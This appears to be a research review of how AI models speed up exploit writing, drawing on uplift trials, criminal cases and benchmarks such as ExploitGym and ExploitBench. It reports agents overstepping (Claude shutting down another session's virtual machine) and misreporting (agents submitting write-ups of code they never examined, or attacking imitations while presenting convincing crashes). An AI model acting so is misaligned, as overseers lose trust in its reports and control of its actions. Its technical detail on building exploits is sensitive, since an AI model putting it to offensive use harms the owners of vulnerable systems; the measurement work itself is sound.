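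In this test, the models worked without human help, with their safeguards disabled and no human defenders to stop them. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results. The goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, so the test doesn't measure skill at leaks or heap grooming.

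A new uplift trial would be hard to design. If it reused RAND's old challenges, almost everyone with a current agent might finish, and the trial would mostly measure whether novices can install and run the software. If it used a target like AISI's network, the people without AI would probably all fail, and the faster model's median run on that network took almost twice as long as RAND gave its participants. For exploit writing, scoring each primitive separately would avoid both problems.

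### What criminals have built with AI

Attackers' own records cover real operators and real targets, but they include no control group. Investigators also see only the records of attackers who get caught or leave their files exposed.

RAND wrote that novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". One attacker's files suggest this was already happening. He used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to breach 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He often gave only vague instructions, and the agent looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code and collected the data. Researchers could read his sessions because he had copied the agents onto someone else's server and the owner noticed. They judged that the agent supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack, though nobody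 knows what he would have managed alone.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is surprisingly small, but the number of techniques someone uses doesn't measure how many of their attacks worked. Anthropic also had to choose accounts with enough detail to study.

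In a May 2026 threat report, Google, which sells both AI models and security services, described what it believed was the first working zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a web-based administration tool. It didn't involve memory corruption. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* explains that the cause was a logic error: a developer had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's own login rules.

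Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to attack many systems at once, but errors in how they implemented the exploit probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The case therefore shows AI helping to produce an exploit but provides less evidence about whether its users could deploy it.

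By the autumn, attackers were giving AI more of the work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) notes that, as of its September report, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets. In November, Google described such a pipeline. Its researchers had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a program that compared popular website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that hadn't updated. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives Google's explanation that AI suits n-days because it mainly has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes, much less than in a search for an unknown flaw. Here AI worked alone on reading and testing, the stages where it should be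 useful according to both rival answers.

The November report also covers attacks in August 2026 on PaperCut, a print-management program. Attackers appear to have used language models to develop and test an exploit and to choose targets, and were attacking on a large scale four days after two flaws in the program became public. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes the flaws as a login bypass and a fault in how the program loads code while running. Neither description suggests memory corruption.

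More attacks are succeeding, but it is hard to say how much AI contributes. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* reports that Google attributes most of the growth to n-days and says only that attackers may be finding AI useful for exploiting them. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities also doubled between January and August, so attackers had more to choose from.

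Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed proofs of concept appeared online. Google thinks language models probably wrote them, and security researchers had to check or discard them while looking for real attacks, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. PHP is written in C, so the flaws may have involved memory corruption, but even then the unverified files would not show that anyone had built an exploit primitive.

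Criminals' apparent preference for simpler bugs is also weak evidence about what AI can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that the agent frameworks now popular with attackers find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities". An attacker who can get in through a faulty login page on an unpatched server has no reason to spend days on a heap layout, whether or not AI could help.

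## Reading code, reproducing the crash and setting up tests

Under both rival answers, AI should speed up the work around the primitive. Researchers have run a controlled experiment on one part of that work, reading code. The evidence on reproducing crashes, setting up test systems, debugging and packaging comes from tests of AI working alone and from practitioners' published accounts of their work.

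### Reading a program without its source

An exploit writer often has only the compiled program and must work out what it does from its machine code, which is called reverse engineering. A decompiler turns the machine code into something like C, but without the original names and comments. The exploit writer goes through the functions one by one, guesses what each does, names it, and returns to it when the guess turns out to be wrong.

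In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded 24 self-described experts and 24 novices doing this for 109 hours in total. This is the EURECOM experiment in which each person worked both with and without AI. The participants studied two small programs, a server and an encrypted file manager, each with 26 functions. A random draw decided which program they studied with AI. On average, people returned to each function nine or ten times and spent about five minutes in it.

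The AI was a chat assistant built into the decompiler. It had buttons for summarising a function, renaming it or its variables, identifying known algorithms, looking for vulnerabilities and explaining a library call, and a text box for other questions. Participants used it 1,517 times. They could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old.

Participants explained in writing how an attacker could read a hidden string, but they did not have to carry out the attack. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. Each person's "understanding rate" was their score divided by the minutes they spent.

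With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a 98% increase based on the unrounded rates. That left no statistically detectable difference between novices and experts. The experts' rate rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The near-doubling is uncertain. When Basque and colleagues checked that their experts were better than their novices, they put the unaided novices at 0.06 points a minute, not 0.04, which would make the gain about a sixth. Participants also decided when to stop, and stopping early can raise the rate. Someone who gives up after 10 minutes with 2 points gets 0.2 points a minute, while someone who works for an hour and scores 7 gets 0.12.

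The study could easily have missed a modest gain among experts, since it included only 24 of them. Testing each person both ways should have made small gains easier to detect, but the analysis treated the two sets of results as if they came from separate groups of people.

### Which kinds of help worked

The AI assistant was best at recognising standard algorithms, such as those for encryption and compression, which textbooks and websites describe in detail. Basque and colleagues found that 85% of the AI's names for 13 such functions were correct, compared with 66% of the participants' names. On the other 37 functions, the AI did no better than the participants, with 57% correct compared with their 65%.

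AI assistance changed how experts divided their time but hardly changed the total. Experts with AI worked roughly 2.4 times as fast as experts without it on four standard algorithms, but took more than three times as long on two functions that the programs' designers had written specially. They may have used the time they saved to study the unusual parts more closely, or the AI's explanations of those parts may have confused them.

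Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that AI had helped them understand functions more quickly, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did. They may have been right about individual functions, but the measured gain for the whole program was close to zero. The developers in METR's study also thought that AI had saved them time when it hadn't.

People who read a summary and then named the function themselves tended to understand more, but names filled in by the AI showed no such link. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces the analyst to commit to a theory of what the code does. Timing seemed to matter too, since nine of the ten best performers with AI asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. The ten worst asked about twice as many questions per function, and they relied on the AI more for long functions, where it was weaker.

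These are correlations, and cause and effect are probably reversed in some of them. A person who is lost will ask more questions, and will repeat them on the fourth visit. Experience with AI didn't predict better results, which is weak evidence against the idea that practice would have led to a larger gain. However, a tool with six buttons leaves less to learn than an agent does.

### Vulnerabilities that weren't there

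Three participants reported nonexistent buffer overflows in the server program, each in a different function. The AI had suggested all three when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The three participants spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. People who used the vulnerability button more also tended to score lower, though people who were stuck may have pressed it more often.

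Basque and colleagues found some misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, and half of those 20 came from people working without AI. EURECOM's own summary of the experiment overstates how often AI suggestions led people astray, putting it at about 20% of sessions. EURECOM also says that experts frequently followed false leads. One expert did complain that the AI had wrongly reported a use-after-free, but Basque and colleagues don't say whether the three people who wrote up nonexistent overflows were experts or novices.

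The real flaws in the two programs were predictable secrets and a command that let users read each other's files. Neither involved memory corruption, so the experiment can show how well people understood code but not how well they understood a memory bug.

Participants also couldn't run the programs or use a debugger, because the researchers wanted to study reading alone. They probably lost more time to the invented overflows than exploit writers would, because an exploit writer who suspects an overflow can try to trigger it and see whether the program crashes. The restriction may also have hidden some benefits of AI assistance, because exploit writers learn much about a bug by watching the program run, and a model can help them interpret what they see.

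A model that can run the program makes far fewer false claims of this kind. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs its Opus 4.6 model had found working alone, and that every one proved real. They work at Anthropic, which sells the model. They credit the result to detectors that catch memory errors as they happen, which separate real bugs from invented ones almost perfectly.

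### The same two programs without the people

In October 2026, several of the same researchers tested nine newer models working alone on the two programs, with five runs on each program (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, *Humans vs. Machines*, 2026). The agents could operate the decompiler but, like the people, couldn't run anything. This time the scale had seven points, and the comparison group was the ten people with the best understanding rates on each program.

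| | Server (score out of 7) | File manager (score out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three leading models took about 11 minutes per program. The ten best people averaged 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager, so these models were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast, respectively. The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent used its tools at most twice and then submitted a complete write-up of things it hadn't seen.

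As in RAND's rerun, the models in these runs were newer than the ones the people had used, so the runs aren't a true third arm. They do show that the expert result from 2024 and 2025 is an outdated guide to what models can read. Doria and colleagues warn that the source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. A model also did the grading, though it agreed with human graders about 95% of the time.

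Larger programs may be harder for the agents. The successful agents read most of the code once, jumping around in it and rarely going back. On the server program, 8% of their function views were repeats, compared with 86% for the people. That works while everything fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too large for even a million-token context window.

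Suppose reading the code takes 20 hours of the hypothetical 100-hour exploit, and an expert can now hand it to an agent that finishes seven times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to about 83, an overall speed-up of 1.2 times. Even this gain assumes the expert trusts the agent's write-up and doesn't need to reread the code before planning a heap layout.

### From a patch to a crash

People usually reproduced an n-day by reading the patch, working out which input reaches the lines it changed and trying variations until something crashed. They could also use a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of generated inputs. Both methods are slow in the Linux kernel, where triggering a bug may take a long sequence of requests in the right order.

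In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try, without human help, to produce proofs of concept for 100 Linux kernel bugs. The bugs came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits, so people had already exploited all of them. The agent received the patch, the source code and a running copy of the vulnerable kernel with a debugger. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it produced a proof of concept for 56 of the 100 bugs. Rerunning the failures raised the total to 64. The agent also did much better than the leading fuzzer designed for this task.

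The successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. Like averages from trials that time only the participants who finish, these figures leave out the failures, which took more than twice as long. Dividing the total time and cost of all 100 attempts by the 56 successes gives about 35 minutes and $7.20 per reproduced crash. That price is still very cheap, though Pu and colleagues didn't time people on the same bugs.

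Two features of the test made success easier. A program without AI built each vulnerable kernel and got it running before the agent started. The kernels also contained a detector that reports memory errors immediately, and an exploit writer would have to rebuild the target without it.

### An Apple patch

Maine and Dang (2026), in *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, describe the same job on a system where Claude had to reverse-engineer the compiled code. They work at Calif, a vulnerability research company that published the case in a series pairing AI models with its own experts. They gave Claude a Mac running the latest version of macOS, a virtual machine running an older one, the company's reverse-engineering tools and a link to Apple's security notes, then left it to work alone.

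Claude listed the patched bugs, ranked them and chose one in the code that connects a Mac to shared network folders. It compared the old and new versions of the code, and a new error message led it to a check that Apple had added. Claude matched the about 800 instructions in the surrounding function to Microsoft's documentation of the file-sharing protocol and worked out that the old version could write past the end of a heap buffer. Maine and Dang say that people usually slow down at this reading stage.

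Claude spent most of its time imitating a file server well enough for the Mac to connect, log in and request a file, which was necessary to reach the bug. The Mac kept dropping the connection. In the finished program, about 25 lines trigger the overflow, and nearly all of the other 750 imitate the server. Going from the security note to a kernel crash took a few hours. Maine and Dang don't estimate how long one of their own researchers would have needed.

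Claude made one serious mistake when it concluded that the bug affected only Macs whose owners had changed an obscure setting, and wrote it up as a curiosity. Maine and Dang doubted this, removed the setting from the test and tried again on a fresh virtual machine, which crashed every time. A victim only had to open a link to the attacker's shared folder. Claude had missed this because it checked what the Mac offers the server but not what the Mac accepts in reply.

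This kind of misreading leads exploit writers to abandon valuable bugs. The experiment that caught it took a few minutes, but somebody had to think of it. After the people found the contradiction, Claude read Apple's published source code and explained it.

Claude also produced a crash for a second bug in the same software, but the trigger was unreliable. Apple's notes describe several of these bugs in nearly identical words, so Maine and Dang can't be certain which entry matches the one they reproduced. Nobody in this case went beyond the crash to build a primitive.

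### Building something to attack

Claude had a prepared virtual machine in the Apple case, and the agent in Pu and colleagues' test had a prepared kernel. Without such preparation, the exploit writer has to build the test system first. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this given only a vulnerability's public identification number. Five models each made three attempts at each of 30 bugs in routers, cameras and similar devices, for 450 runs.

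In 204 of the runs (45%), the agent didn't get the real device software running, so it wrote an imitation of the vulnerable program and attacked that. The reports often looked convincing, with a valid crash and correct attack syntax, but they proved nothing about the device. Only 16 runs triggered the real bug. Ten of the 30 bugs were buffer overflows, and only 4 of the 150 runs on those succeeded, all by the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

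Many runs failed because the model gave up early. For one Xiaomi bug, 14 of the 15 runs assumed the vulnerable software was no longer available. The remaining run checked the manufacturer's website and downloaded the software. This persistence explains why GLM-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, according to He and colleagues.

Devices like these are unusually hard to work with because their software expects particular hardware and often a different type of processor, so the agent must simulate both. Six of the 16 successes came from a device with the same type of processor as the test machine. A person who owned the router could skip most of this work, and someone watching the agent could have told it to go back to the real program.

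Ordinary software can also be hard to set up if it needs several services at once. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports that agents tested on 80 web vulnerabilities handled simple flaws in code libraries well but consistently failed when they had to set up several components and a login system. Five months later, Claude set up such a system with a person directing it.

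### Forty-four prompts

On 26 March 2026, the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, announced a patch for a kernel bug that let an attacker overflow a buffer by sending the file-sharing service too much data. Three days later, Calif asked Claude to exploit it. *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (Ryan A., 2026) reports that the job took about eight hours. Claude was working for about four of those hours, and the operator was away for much of the time. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, and a root shell is a command line with full control of the machine.) Calif's shorter post of the same title (2026) says the work ran from 9:45 a.m. to 5 p.m., slightly over seven hours.

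Ryan A. lists six problems that Claude had to solve. They belong to quite different stages.

| What Claude achieved | Stage |
|---|---|
| Built a FreeBSD virtual machine with file sharing, a login service and remote debugging | Test system |
| Used crash reports to correct a wrong calculation of where the overflow landed | Debugging the control-flow hijack |
| Delivered a program too big for one message, in 15 rounds | Getting from the hijack to its own code |
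| Shut down each hijacked part of the server cleanly, so that the rest kept running | Reliability |
| Started an ordinary program with full privileges from inside the kernel | Getting from its own code to a root shell |
| Traced a mysterious crash to settings left behind by the debugger | Debugging the test system |

The first and last rows are clearly work around the primitive, and so is most of the second. Setting up the login service was a large part of the job, because the faulty code runs only for logged-in users and Claude had to get the whole setup working before it could trigger the bug. The debugger problem arose because earlier failed attempts had crashed the machine into FreeBSD's debugger, which left settings that made later attempts fail too. It wouldn't have come up on a fresh target, but a person could have lost a day to it.

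The other three rows concern the exploit itself. Claude turned a single overflow into a primitive, a series of controlled writes to kernel memory, and then took control of the machine. So this case includes more than routine work, even though it involved no leak.

Calif published all 44 of the operator's prompts, which show where the operator's attention went. Nine of the first ten deal with the test machine or triggering the bug. The next 20 are mostly about the exploit. The last 14 are nearly all about packaging: a cleaner script that accepts any target address, a simpler network connection, a fuller write-up and a retest.

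Several of the operator's prompts corrected Claude. Early on, Claude was compiling something, and the operator asked why it wasn't testing the real FreeBSD module inside the virtual machine. This looks like the start of the substitution that spoiled many of He and colleagues' runs, but here the operator stopped it with two short messages. Later the operator rejected two shortcuts that would have worked only for someone who already had access to the machine. Claude also shut down another session's virtual machine, apparently mistaking it for an old one of its own, and the operator told it to leave that machine alone.

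Claude may have adapted an existing solution for one part of the exploit, although Calif says it wrote everything itself. In the fifteenth prompt, the operator told Claude to read a different FreeBSD exploit in a neighbouring folder to see how it obtained a root shell. This step is in the fifth row of the table, and Ryan A. calls it the deepest technical challenge of the six. Calif also says that Claude's two versions of the exploit worked on the first try. That can only refer to the finished versions, because the log and the write-up describe many earlier failures.

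The case is weak evidence about how much AI helps with packaging an exploit for others. Claude produced a script that somebody else could run and instructions for building a target, which are chores that exploit writers often put off. But the operator had to ask repeatedly, and once complained that the supposedly final file looked unfinished. Ryan A. calls the result reliable without saying how many times anyone ran it. Each round of the exploit uses up one of the server's workers, so it fails on a machine with a single processor.

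It's impossible to calculate an uplift from this evidence because Calif didn't record how long the operator spent reading output and typing, and no one has timed an expert doing the job without AI. The operator also knew what a working exploit needed, so the case doesn't show what a beginner would have managed. One reader commented that the same model had refused to write this exploit for them.

### "What was done in the 90s"

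Another reader of Calif's post objected that the bug was a stack overflow without address randomisation or stack protection, so AI had reached the level of 1990s exploit development. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), adds that FreeBSD had already announced the bug and that the vulnerable function was known.

The critics are right that the usual defences were missing. FreeBSD 14 loads its kernel at the same addresses every time, so Claude could look up the location of any code it needed without leaking an address. The operator told Claude that this lack of randomisation should make the job easy. The overflowed buffer was on the stack, where its position relative to the data that controls the program is fixed, so Claude did not need to groom the heap. A secret value on the stack would normally have caught the overflow,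 but FreeBSD's compiler settings add one only to functions that contain text buffers, and this buffer held integers. Carlini and colleagues agree that every mitigation that would normally have stopped such an attack happened to be missing.

However, comparing the result to the 1990s goes too far. FreeBSD blocks the execution of data, so Claude had to chain together pieces of the kernel's own code, a technique that became standard in the 2000s. It had to do this over a network, through a login system, without crashing the server. FreeBSD had already announced the bug, but this doesn't weaken a claim about n-days, because attackers who exploit them start from the same announcement.

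Flyingpenguin mainly criticizes a second exploit for the same bug, which Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that Mythos found and exploited the bug without human help, whereas Opus 4.6, the model Calif used, needed guidance. Carlini told flyingpenguin by email that he had built the FreeBSD test environment himself and adapted the software that ran the model before starting it. A person had therefore done the first job in Ryan A.'s table, though this doesn't undermine the claim about the exploit. In Calif's run, Claude did that job itself, with help from about nine prompts, so the two runs aren't a clean comparison of working with and without an operator.

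The same blog post gives an example of a model detecting a bug without finding a way to exploit it. AISLE, a security company, gave the bug to eight models with downloadable weights, and all eight detected it. One of them, Qwen3 32B, rated its severity correctly but described it as impossible to exploit.

Neither of Calif's two cases shows Claude completing an exploit that needs both an address leak and heap grooming. On FreeBSD, Claude started from an announcement and gained control of the machine, but the target required neither technique. A full exploit of the Apple bug would probably have required both, because the bug corrupts the heap of a kernel that randomises its addresses, but Calif stopped at the crash. The Linux n-days that Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview also corrupted the heap of a kernel with randomised addresses.

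## Constructing leaks and read/write access

Another Calif case, involving the file-transfer program rsync, did require both a leak and heap corruption. One rsync bug reveals memory contents and another overflows a heap buffer. An article in the hacker magazine Phrack had already explained how to combine them to take over a server without logging in. *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit* (Ryan A. and Duong, 2026) describes two sessions. In the first, a colleague gave Claude the article and got a working exploit for one type of processor. In the second, Ryan A. or Duong gave Claude the colleague's exploit and development log and asked it to reproduce the result on another type.

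### Ninety-four minutes on rsync

The second session has a timeline, which Claude reconstructed from the server's logs and the dates on files.

| What Claude achieved | Minutes from start | Time taken (minutes) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working library for rsync's network protocol | 0–30 | 30 | 32% |
| The information leak | 30–37 | 7 | 7% |
| An overflow that reached the intended memory | 37–59 | 22 | 23% |
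| A command of its choice running on the server | 59–94 | 35 | 37% |

Writing the protocol library was supporting work, separate from building the primitives. Claude needed the library only because the colleague had forgotten to pass on a file, and rebuilt it by reading rsync's source code and comparing its own network traffic with the real program's. Work on the primitives, meaning the leak and the overflow, took 29 minutes, or 31% of the total. Ryan A. and Duong say the time was split about evenly between the library, the leak and the final bug. This matches their timestamps only if the time for the leak includes the 22 minutes spent on the overflow.

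The last stage was mostly debugging. The overflow crashed part of the server, but nothing else seemed to happen. The machine had no debugger, so Claude wrote small substitutes. After half an hour, it found that its exploit had hijacked the program and started a command, but rsync had already overwritten part of that command. Claude fixed this in five minutes. The finished exploit took about five minutes to run, and after one more prompt Claude cut that to 14 seconds.

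Seven minutes is very fast for a leak, but the article had explained the method, and the colleague's exploit already used it on the other processor. Claude still had to notice that the useful address had moved and find it. This is real work on a primitive, and exploit writers often have to do it, but it is much easier than designing the leak. The shares also come from AI-assisted work.

The colleague's session is a better test of construction because Claude started with only the article. Claude also needed more guidance. It tried to invent its own memory layout for the overflow, which was more complicated than the published one, and the colleague twice told it to follow the article. He made these corrections at the step that matters most here, but he only had to know that the article contained the answer. Ryan A. and Duong give no times for this session.

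### From a crash to an exploit

A harder test gives the model a patch but no published method. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, with no operator helping the model. They work at Anthropic, which sells the models, and they switched off the public models' safeguards.

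For each Firefox patch, the model received the changed source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed the developers' test for each fix, since it can show how to trigger the bug. The model had no internet access and attacked a standalone version of the engine instead of the whole browser.

Six models each had three tries per patch to write a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched build but not the patched one. For each bug where a model succeeded, Xiao and colleagues gave that model a working proof of concept and three more tries to build an exploit, with the same limit of three million tokens. The exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach.

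| | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The two models were fairly close at producing crashes, but Mythos exploited a much larger share of its crashes. On Firefox, Mythos turned 57% of its crashes into exploits, compared with 18% for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. On Windows, the figures were 44% and 0%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times.

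Exploits took much longer than crashes. Mythos produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 of the 14 crashes within 40 minutes. Its first exploit took just under an hour, including the time for the crash, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. These times are from the fastest of three tries on each bug, so they leave out the failures.

Opus 4.6 produced one Firefox exploit in this study. Anthropic had tested the same model on the same engine in March 2026, and Oh compared that test with his own browser exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes the strongest models of February 2026 as barely able to develop exploits even with most defences off.

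### Three primitives and no exploit

The Windows test removed much of the work that surrounds writing an exploit. The model had no source code, but Xiao and colleagues gave it decompiled code, a list of the functions the patch changed, Microsoft's short description of the bug and a running copy of the vulnerable system. Scripts compiled its test programs, copied them to that system and reported any crash. The model started as an ordinary user and had to gain full control of the machine.

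Starting from the patches, Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 bugs for about $2,200 in model fees, or roughly $120 each. Its eight full exploits cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each, so most of the money went on turning crashes into full exploits.

Opus 4.8 built no full exploit. In several trials it obtained arbitrary read, arbitrary write and a leak that defeated the kernel's address randomisation, but it couldn't combine them to take control. The gap between the two models therefore comes at least partly from the difficulty of making primitives work together.

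Xiao and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. A leak may need a different heap arrangement from a write, and both have to work in the same run without crashing the machine. The exploit writer must also choose something to overwrite that the remaining mitigations don't protect. A model can solve each of these problems separately and still not find a plan that solves them all together.

Human experts also misjudge which bugs can lead to control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

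Xiao and colleagues did not test their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Specialists built the test systems, prepared the decompiled code and checked the results, and nobody without expertise took part. The eight Firefox exploits also took longer than an afternoon. As a human baseline, they cite past attacks that came weeks after a patch, but those weeks include time when nobody was working on the exploit.

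### Nine hundred crashes to exploit

ExploitGym isolates this part of the work on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues give the agent an input that already triggers the bug, a description, the source code and a running target, but by default they withhold the patch. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The main runs had a two-hour limit, with safeguards and standard mitigations switched off. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

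Wang and colleagues then reran the successful tasks with the mitigations on.

| | Exploits with mitigations off | Of those, exploits with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The tests with mitigations are useful evidence about leaks because they included address randomisation for every kind of target. Without randomisation, an agent can often skip the leak, as Claude did on FreeBSD. With randomisation and the other defences on, Mythos kept 29% of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. Missing leaks can't explain the whole fall, since the V8 sandbox and other defences were turned on at the same time. Some of the surviving exploits got past randomisation by guessing part of an address instead of leaking all of it.

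With mitigations off, Mythos solved 17.5% of the tasks, but some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Together, the models solved 239 tasks, counting some runs with a six-hour limit. In those longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos was still adding exploits after two hours. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had classified a bug as unexploitable.

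The totals also exclude cases where the agent broke in through a different bug. Mythos did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, usually because they found a more useful flaw nearby. This would help an attacker, but it doesn't show that the model could turn the assigned crash into a primitive.

Wang and colleagues trace how GPT-5.4 built one V8 exploit. Its starting input crashed only a developer version of the engine and caused a harmless error in the normal version. The agent worked out what the bug depended on and changed the input so that the normal version read past the end of an object. It confirmed this by examining the neighbouring memory, then groomed the heap and leaked stable addresses. It used these to build an arbitrary read, then located the system's standard library and hijacked the program. The bug became public after the model's training data ended, so the agent couldn't have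 memorised a solution.

In this case, AI working alone reproduced the crash, built the leak and gained read access. But address randomisation and the V8 sandbox were off. When Wang and colleagues turned these defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code.

### Where each model stopped

ExploitGym records only whether an exploit worked, while ExploitBench also shows where a failed attempt stopped. Lee and Brumley group the 16 abilities it tests into five tiers: running the faulty code, triggering the bug, building primitives inside the V8 sandbox, building them outside it (including leaks and arbitrary read and write), and taking control. Unlike most ExploitGym runs, ExploitBench runs keep V8's normal mitigations on, and the agent does receive the patch. For each model and tier, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model reached that tier in at least one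 of three runs.

| | Ran faulty code | Triggered bug | Primitive inside sandbox | Primitive outside sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 could trigger bugs but built nothing from them. Gemini and Sonnet built limited primitives but couldn't escape the sandbox. Mythos had primitives inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and escaped on 21 of them. The loss of 14 bugs was its largest drop between any two tiers. Lee and Brumley's statement that the sandbox was no barrier to Mythos is therefore true only of the 21 bugs on which it escaped.

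Once outside, Mythos completed the exploit and ran its own code on 18 of 21 bugs. On Windows, by contrast, Opus 4.8 had general primitives but couldn't complete the chain. The hardest stage therefore depends on both the target and the model.

The kind of bug also mattered, at least for the weaker models. Several built primitives from bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, but none of the public models built any from bugs in V8's JavaScript compiler. Mythos succeeded with both kinds. Lee and Brumley explain that the route from a WebAssembly bug to a primitive is short and well documented, while exploiting a compiler bug requires reasoning about several stages of optimisation and their timing. Models may be relying on published methods, as Claude did with rsync.

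Mythos also exploited one of the bugs in a way that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed but dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information described the technique.

A leak is useful only if the exploit can repeat it, so each exploit had to work in three rounds with different memory layouts. Lee and Brumley's audit found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, which the agent had either leaked once or guessed, instead of a repeatable leak. All of them failed.

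Mythos took longer to reach the later tiers, averaging 38 minutes to trigger a bug, 76 to build its first primitive inside the sandbox and 125 to build one outside. Each average covers only the runs that got that far, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate of how long each stage took. Lee and Brumley write that each step took about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their averages rise only from 139 turns for the first primitive inside the sandbox to 206 for the first one outside.

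Anthropic's role in these results is also unclear. Lee and Brumley say it was not involved in the measurements, while Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to be verified. Bugcrowd, Brumley's employer, sells environments for training models on similar tasks. Brumley warned against extrapolating from one unusually sophisticated target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*.

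### Hints without a human

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Mythos reached the top tier on 21 bugs with "occasional human hints". No human gave any hints, so the result isn't evidence about what an operator adds. Lee and Brumley's software automatically sent messages telling an agent to submit something if it had gone 50 turns without doing so, to consolidate its work after three-quarters of the turns, and to continue if it stopped early. None of the messages contained technical advice. The figure of 21 also combines the runs with and without messages.

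With messages alone, Mythos built primitives outside the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but got outside it on one instead of two. Gemini did much worse with the messages, partly because connection failures ended more of its runs early.

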